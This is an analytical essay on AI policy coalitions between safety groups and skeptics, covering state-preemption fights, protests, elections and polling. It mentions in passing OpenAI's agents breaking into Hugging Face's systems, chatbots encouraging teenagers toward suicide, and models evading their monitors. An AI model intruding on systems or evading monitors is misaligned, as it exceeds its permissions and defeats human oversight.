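Safety groups got the most of what they wanted. The clause on superintelligence repeats the conditions of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word, and the ban on self-improving AI is stricter than the waiting period Dario Amodei proposes. People who doubt AI's capabilities can sign too, because they want companies to describe their products honestly, and they give up nothing by supporting a ban on superintelligence if they think it is impossible.

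Unions and artists got much vaguer promises. One principle would let people delete their personal data from training sets. An illustrator could use it to remove her home address, but probably not her drawings. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed but attached a supplement, in which it supports the "spirit" of the principles and adds eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It also warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The omissions may have made agreement easier, since a clause against data centers, for example, would have put the coalition at odds with construction unions.

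The declaration isn't binding, and it is too general to serve as a bill. AFT president Randi Weingarten, who helped draft it, told Nguyen that its purpose was to build a coalition broad enough to worry lawmakers. Her union could press for child safety alone, but legislators would find it harder to ignore unions, churches and conservatives together. The institute's poll found majority support for the principles, and the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states, according to Hardin. As a charity, it can't endorse candidates. That month, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with the institute on crisis counselor training and a form for reporting harm from AI. These measures could help some families, but they are small compared with a ban on superintelligence.

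### The fight over state AI laws

The coalition against federal preemption formed before the declaration and has achieved more. In 2025 House Republicans passed President Trump's budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known about the ban. Woolf describes opposition from Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Labor groups called the states "our last line of defense" in a letter published by the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions.

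Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who supported the ban, negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained angrily to her office. Blackburn then co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban, which passed 99 to 1. The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network took part in the debate, recalls that by one in the morning everyone could see the ban lacked the votes, so its supporters had little reason to hold out.

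Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. On November 20 the AFL-CIO urged House members to keep preemption out of it, calling it "outrageous" that technology companies were back so soon. Labor groups made the same request in a separate letter hosted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. House Republican leaders left preemption out of the final bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the industry had used up a lot of political goodwill and gained little.

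Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

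Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before a court could decide, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. According to EPIC, the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. The coalition's victories in blocking a federal ban on state AI laws preserve states' right to regulate AI, but they don't stop a state from weakening its own rules.

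The coalition faced its hardest test in June 2026, when a draft bill offered safety groups much of what they wanted. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft, called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office acknowledged that this would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, so artists would have lost that disclosure rule.

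Two safety-minded groups rejected the trade. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought state laws did far more for children and consumers. Both defended their allies' causes as well as their own, though neither mentioned training data in the statements Roll Call quotes. The Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, describing the draft as a comprehensive safety bill and urging Congress to legislate soon.

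The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions rejected the draft with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. A coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), praised the draft's provisions on worker training and transparency but argued that Congress could pass those separately. Parts of the industry also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so the coalition was not solely responsible for what happened next.

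The sponsors gave way and revised their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers only in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, and not in training data. The government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

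The revision divided safety groups less sharply. Encode, which had worked with the sponsors, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the government's power to halt a model's deployment but objected that companies would still be the first to decide whether to release a risky one.

On November 19 Trahan proposed a further concession, "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. This is close to the "floor, not a ceiling" that the AFL-CIO requested in a letter that the Economic Policy Institute published and that Americans for Responsible Innovation also appears to have signed. The wording still matters, because a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a court would find it harder to say whether one kind of audit is more protective than another.

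As of early December, Congress has passed no law that broadly preempts state AI rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes such a law less likely, but Trump can veto a bill that regulates AI more than he wants.

Voters mostly side with the states. In the Institute for Family Studies' national survey, 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, and in polling by the AI Policy Institute only 16% would bar state laws. Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which each respondent judged one invented candidate whose party and position on AI varied at random. In the states where Trump did best in 2024, supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates with voters from both parties. In the most Democratic states, Republican voters preferred candidates who supported preemption. The Institute for Family Studies campaigns against preemption and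 signed the declaration, but uniform opposition across states would have helped its cause more than this mixed result. The experiment mentioned only one issue at a time, so it probably exaggerates how many votes preemption would change in a real election.

### Joint endorsements, marches and statements

Unions and safety groups had worked together before the preemption fight. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Understanding AI. The union supported the bill even though it would have given actors no new control over digital replicas.

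Joint protests have been harder to manage. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug organized a march in London. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb." He did not want to support what he saw as a general left-wing hostility to technology companies. He still thinks groups that disagree deeply should be able to ally, but he felt the other side wasn't cooperating with him. This is only one marcher's account, and some on the left may have found the speeches about extinction just as irritating.

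The organizers of the San Francisco march three weeks later avoided that problem by asking for less. Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, wanted a demand that AI companies' leaders and employees could support, so the marchers asked each company to commit to pausing if all the others paused too. Trazzi had tested the idea in September 2025 with a two-and-a-half-week hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. No company agreed at the time, but Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said "I think so" when a journalist asked him four months later whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined.

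The San Francisco march drew about 200 people, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests about AI safety, and several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. The marchers wanted each AI company to agree to pause if all its rivals did. This demand drew a larger crowd because it left out details such as who would verify a pause. Companies could also easily agree to it in principle, since none would have to act until all its rivals did.

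Safety groups also pay people who don't share their fears. ControlAI, a British safety group, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000. SciShow's host, Hank Green, leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A fellowship in Berkeley required video creators to devote 60% of their work for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work. Safety groups reach more people through these arrangements, but the creators decide much of the content.

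The broadest agreement in late 2026 was on a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company," which the Center for AI Safety organized on November 18. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Signers included Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed predictions of an AI catastrophe, and some people who want AI to advance faster. Organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers would disagree about what Anthropic should do next, because Tegmark thinks its work is dangerous, while an accelerationist might sign because he thinks its warnings are hypocritical.

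### Humans First

Humans First tried to unite left and right against AI companies but gave up within months. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. In March 2026 it held a town hall in a New York church, where Joe Allen, the former correspondent for Bannon's program, sat in the back while three organizers from the left spoke. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported an audience of close to 75. The organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors.

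A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives", and the left lost its place in the group. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, became its leader. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said of the earlier mix of left and right, "In theory, it was a great idea," but she thought the two sides worked too differently and even used different vocabularies.

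On May 18 the conservative version published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies released them. About two weeks later Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews. This was much less than the signers had asked for, and Trump may have acted for other reasons. Still, a group that included Sanders supporters would have had little chance of a sympathetic hearing from this White House.

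Some people on the left had distrusted the group from the start. Spitfire News accepts that the people at the town hall were sincere but asks who would enforce the laws they were supporting. Federal child-safety rules would take effect under Trump, and Florida's under DeSantis. Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, has strongly hinted that she wants it to limit what children can read about being transgender. A left-wing parent who worries about chatbots might therefore oppose a bill she would have accepted from a different government.

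Florida's bill on companion chatbots would probably have required age checks, which added to that distrust. Allen dismissed the objection to age checks when Spitfire News raised it. Neither side changed its position, and the Republican house speaker, not the left, eventually blocked the bill.

Some conservatives distrust Humans First for the opposite reason. The Center for AI Safety's early backers included Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of repackaging a regulatory program to sell it to the right. Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the center before she joined. People who suspect hidden sponsors are unlikely to believe her even if this is true, and safety groups will have the same problem whenever they help start a campaign for someone else to lead.

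### Rival candidates

Safety groups and the left have also supported opposing candidates in Democratic primaries. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. A super PAC led by Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported Foushee, who won narrowly in March. Even so, organizers at the San Francisco march later that month told one another that "we have Bernie on our side."

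Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and the AI industry has far more money to give them than its critics do. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two super PACs that would target politicians who want to restrict AI. One target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Congress. A co-founder of the data company Palantir, where Bores used to work, helped pay for advertisements accusing him of profiting from surveillance tools that the company sells to immigration authorities. Bores says he quit over that work.

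The advertisements attacked a candidate whom safety groups had reason to support, using an argument that many left-wing skeptics would agree with. Bores lost the primary in June, according to Schwartz's *Where Tech Political Spending Goes Next*. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, so the defeat doesn't prove that the tactic worked. But the tactic is easy to repeat, because almost anyone who understands AI well enough to regulate it has worked with a company that some skeptics dislike.

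### Which dangers are real

Disagreements about facts have caused less open conflict than elections have, but they make each side's campaigns awkward for the other. Opponents of data centers often emphasize water use, a complaint some safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated. Safety groups risk their reputation for accuracy if they repeat it, but correcting it may offend the data centers' neighbors, whom they hope to recruit. The declaration avoids the subject, while Sanders's data center bill includes environmental conditions alongside safety ones.

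Talk of extinction also puts off some skeptics. When Sanders began to warn about it, Brian Merchant, the labor writer, told Understanding AI that this was "alienating among certain people on the labor left." To some of them, such warnings sound like more industry hype. Sanders kept the warnings and added concerns about job losses, privacy and electricity bills, so each group can support part of his message and ignore the rest.

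Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for both safety groups and their opponents has polarized the field. Policymakers now treat AI safety as something to support or resist, she argues, while the technology's effects on civil rights get too little attention. Her center still signed the declaration.

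### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and others in the industry blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers", their term for people who warn of extinction. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

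The post shows that the book may have interested the suspect, but not that it caused the attack, and many people have read the same warnings without hurting anyone. Lehane also had a stake in the accusation, since OpenAI was among the backers of super PACs that were already using the word "doomers" against supporters of regulation. Still, the concern isn't baseless, because people who believe a company is about to kill everyone could talk themselves into violence. Safety groups have reason to discourage that, even if their own demands are entirely lawful.

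The accusation targeted safety groups, not people angry about jobs, art or data centers, so it gave other skeptics a reason to keep their distance. Many already suspected safety groups of the opposite, helping AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, denies that this is anyone's goal. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt them.

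## Should skeptics and safety groups form one movement?

Since 2025, people in AI safety have argued about whether to build a mass movement and whether to build it with people who dislike AI for other reasons. The case for an alliance rests on four claims:

1. Safety groups are too few to win alone.
2. Skeptics want enough of the same things.
3. A joint movement would keep catastrophic risk in the laws that result.
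4. Safety groups would gain more in power than they lost in credibility.

Alex McCoy and John Sherman argue for an alliance in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. McCoy then led left-wing outreach at Humans First, and Sherman, a former television producer, runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. In September 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which urges funders of safety work to stay away from such efforts.

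### Too few to win alone

McCoy says persuasion will never match the industry's money and political influence unless safety groups ally with larger constituencies. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports AI companies, has reported raising more than $75 million, while the San Francisco march drew about 200 people. Voters don't offset that disadvantage, since in the poll Jain reported, few of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue.

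Gabriel Alfour of the safety group ControlAI has evidence that a small group can make progress by itself. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. ControlAI openly discusses extinction in the campaign, although some people had advised it to talk about "current issues" instead. But backing a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a bill that rich companies oppose.

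Quiet lobbying has worked too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and few voters had reason to defend it.

Leicht doesn't really dispute that safety groups need public support. He thinks public opposition convinced 99 senators to vote against preemption in 2025. In his view, it worked because it was genuine and nobody could trace it to an organized safety campaign.

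### What moves people to act

The Seismic Foundation's *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Transformer reports, based on this research, that extinction comes last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, but the research supports a narrower claim about which messages people find compelling.

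Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, but it doesn't measure what people worry about or how many would act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The result for weapons also matters, because safety groups count AI-assisted bioweapons among the catastrophes they want to prevent and could talk about them without departing from their own concerns.

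The ranking supports McCoy and Sherman's argument about recruitment, since a campaign about jobs and children should attract more people than one about extinction. It also supports Leicht's argument about what would happen next, because people who joined over jobs would have little reason to hold out for a clause on runaway AI. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement narrowly focused on AI safety is a bad idea, but they want to build a broader one around everyday harms.

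Even recruiting may be harder than the ranking suggests. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was up to them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries in which political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action.

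### Whether skeptics want the same things

Skeptics and safety researchers both support transparency, liability and outside testing. McCoy thinks they have more in common. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" and says the disease is a small set of billionaires who answer to nobody. On this view, someone who thinks AI is junk and someone who thinks it could take over the world have the same opponent.

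Skeptics and safety groups have a common opponent, but they don't agree on what legislation they want. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that the coalition against preemption held together because its members only had to oppose the proposal, and that it splits over what Congress should pass instead. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about tactics because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Opponents of AI have no such shared goal. A halt to data centers would please people living nearby and PauseAI members, but it would give illustrators no control over the pictures companies have already copied.

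The two sides also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expects safety advocates in a broad alliance to be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, and gives data centers' water use as an example. Leicht adds that many of AI's critics prefer to describe it as a scam. A joint movement would have trouble persuading legislators both that AI barely works and that it may escape human control.

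PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That keeps the goal clear but excludes anyone who wants rules or payment without a pause.

### Whether catastrophic risk would stay in the law

McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organized groups that take part will shape the laws. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how everyday worries could produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Anger over chatbots that encouraged suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections. Lawmakers could later extend all of these to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into one environmental agenda, though they admit the process could stall at age limits for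 chatbots.

California's new law on children's chatbots requires audits, which support a profession that could take on other work. But an auditor who can tell whether a chatbot flirts with teenagers may not know how to test whether a model can evade its monitors. Safety groups would still have to get tests for evasion written into law.

Leicht thinks safety groups would fail in such an alliance. Almost every other group in it has a bigger constituency, so when negotiators have to give something up, they will drop the clause on catastrophic risk. He also thinks safety policy changes too fast for a mass movement. A campaign built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would be unworkable today, and members often see a change of demands as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were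 falling, but people can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that an anti-AI movement is forming whether or not Leicht wants one, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. It also argues that they are unlikely to have just enough influence to do damage but not enough to get what they want. Leicht answered that he also expects the movement to form, but he fears exactly this limited influence. Safety advocates might help make a pause popular and still be unable to add the international agreement it needs.

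Leicht's answer is convincing for policies that fail if one piece is missing, such as a treaty, but weaker for policies like incident reporting, where even a rough version would give the public useful information.

### The cost in credibility

Leicht says a movement would put AI safety's two assets at risk, its genuine public support and its respected experts. If officials can trace a wave of phone calls to a safety funder, they may dismiss all public concern as manufactured. Critics made a similar accusation against Humans First. Researchers may also get blamed for what the angriest protesters say.

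Sherman's own career shows how quickly that can happen. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the race between AI companies by burning down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the remark and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

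But Sherman's main concern is extinction, and the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had also written about extinction. Neither case came from an alliance with unions or parents. On the other hand, Transformer found that people in the AI world quickly condemned the attack, while many people outside it cheered online. A broader movement would include some of those people.

Radical protest doesn't always hurt moderates. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht replies that this works only when the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, which is hard when the two groups share funders.

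In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht proposes keeping the most technical safety questions out of public debate until at least the next presidential election, so that officials can compromise. He admits that this delays the public's say and that it troubles him. It should trouble safety groups too, because many skeptics mainly want a say, and a plan to settle the rules before they get one would confirm their suspicions. The field has already lost some trust through secrecy. When researchers asked 17 prominent safety experts about the field's mistakes, one of the main complaints was that it was too insular.

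Leicht accepts some popular campaigns and prefers those run by small organizations with a single issue, such as work or copyright. His model is Encode, a youth group that made progress by campaigning against sexual abuse images of children.

### What skeptics ask about safety groups

Skeptics have their own reasons to hesitate. Many suspect that safety groups help the industry, for three reasons:

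1. Talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products.
2. It draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now.
3. It comes from people with ties to those companies.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a well-known version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarizes it as claiming that talk of existential risk concerns speculative abilities, diverts attention from harms people can already demonstrate, and suits technology companies. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, because a researcher could sincerely fear extinction and still make a chatbot sound more impressive than it is.

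The claim that warnings about AI are advertising is partly right. A company that warns that its software might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the software is powerful. But the warning also invites a ban, which may be why none of the company heads Max Tegmark invited to sign the Statement on Superintelligence did so. And a warning can be true even if it is good advertising. OpenAI's agents, for example, did break into Hugging Face's systems.

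Some of AI's critics think hype is the wrong target. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that ending all the hype would solve hardly any problems, because the trouble is the political projects that AI serves. A skeptic who accepts this can work with people who think AI is very powerful, because her objection doesn't depend on AI being weak.

Critics disagree about how far to push the complaint about distraction. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes long-term risks seriously but that extreme positions on superintelligence get in the way of effective rules. AlgorithmWatch could plausibly join a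 safety group in supporting a law on incident reports. That would be harder for someone who wants all talk of doomsday to stop.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

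Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in the third, they gave all three ratings.

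The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
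| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, the rise of 0.18, is statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact just missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. That drop would be concerning on its own, but the third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

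The results therefore give little support to the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They give some support to the claim about advertising, because the warnings made AI seem more powerful, but the experiments didn't measure whether people wanted to use AI or invest in it.

People read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is quite different from following years of news coverage. They could also rate both dangers highly, while an editor has one front page and a Senate committee has limited time for hearings. Hanna and Bender's complaint applies at least as much to editors and legislators, whom the experiments didn't test, as to readers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing this study to say that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University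 of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Lawmakers can neglect one danger of AI when they address another. The draft Great American AI Act would have given up a state law on training data in return for rules on catastrophic risk. Two safety-minded groups opposed that trade, and skeptics can fairly give them credit for it. But a legislature can address both kinds of danger, as New York did by passing laws on powerful models and on children's chatbots.

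### Ties to the companies

The complaint about ties to AI companies is the easiest to document. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared dangerous AI, and many safety researchers work at AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." Felix de Simone of PauseAI US similarly objects to colleagues who still see some AI companies as the "good guys".

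These ties are much weaker in some groups than in others. Yoshua Bengio wants safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, and PauseAI wants to halt work at all of them. A skeptic could ask a possible ally whether it takes money from AI companies or their investors, and whether it has supported a law that would cost them a lot. A group that failed this test might still be right about the danger, but skeptics would have good reason not to let it negotiate for them.

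### Three ways to cooperate on one bill

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt data center construction is a useful test because skeptics and safety groups both have reasons to support it. They could work on it as one movement, as a coalition for this bill only, or in separate campaigns that avoid harming each other.

A single movement would have joint leaders and one list of demands. Its members would all have to defend every demand, so people who think superintelligence is a fantasy would be campaigning to stop it from causing human extinction. Construction workers who want the jobs would probably stay out.

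Suppose Senate leaders then offered to pass the halt without the ban on exporting AI hardware. Neighbors would lose nothing, but safety groups would lose the clause meant to stop development from moving abroad. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, expects politicians to accept a deal like this before an election. He thinks a halt in the United States alone would be worse than none, because money and talent would regroup outside democratic control. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers that some safety advocates would welcome the slowdown anyway. It also predicts that national security officials would oppose a halt by one country, and that the president would either veto it or seek an international one. Safety groups would be relying on a lot of predictions. In a single movement, a safety group that disliked the deal would have to go along with the majority or leave publicly.

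In a coalition for one bill, each group would support the text in its own name and say beforehand which changes would end its support. A safety group could say it would leave if the export ban were removed. Sponsors would care about losing a small group only if it offered something they needed, such as experts who can explain to a committee how companies might evade the halt. The coalition might also shrink once the halt passed, because neighbors would have what they wanted before anyone had written the rules on approving AI products. Safety groups would therefore do better to seek those rules in the same bill.

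Separate campaigns would require much less agreement. Residents would go to zoning meetings without mentioning superintelligence, and safety groups would lobby for testing and export controls without repeating claims about water. Neither would bargain away what the other wants. A safety group that shared Leicht's view of the bill could say so, but it wouldn't call the bill's supporters Luddites, as he does, or offer to help defeat the bill in exchange for a testing law. This approach would add few votes for the bill.

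For safety groups that want the halt, the coalition is the best of these choices because it adds support and lets them leave if the bill gets worse. Those who think a national halt would backfire should campaign separately. A single movement would last longer than either arrangement. It can train organizers and keep its members between bills, while a coalition has to start again each time. Sherman wants that permanence when he calls safety groups "islands" that need an ocean to connect them. Regular meetings between independent groups, which Rogers suggests as a way to find a common aim, would provide some of that permanence without requiring an illustrator to campaign on extinction.
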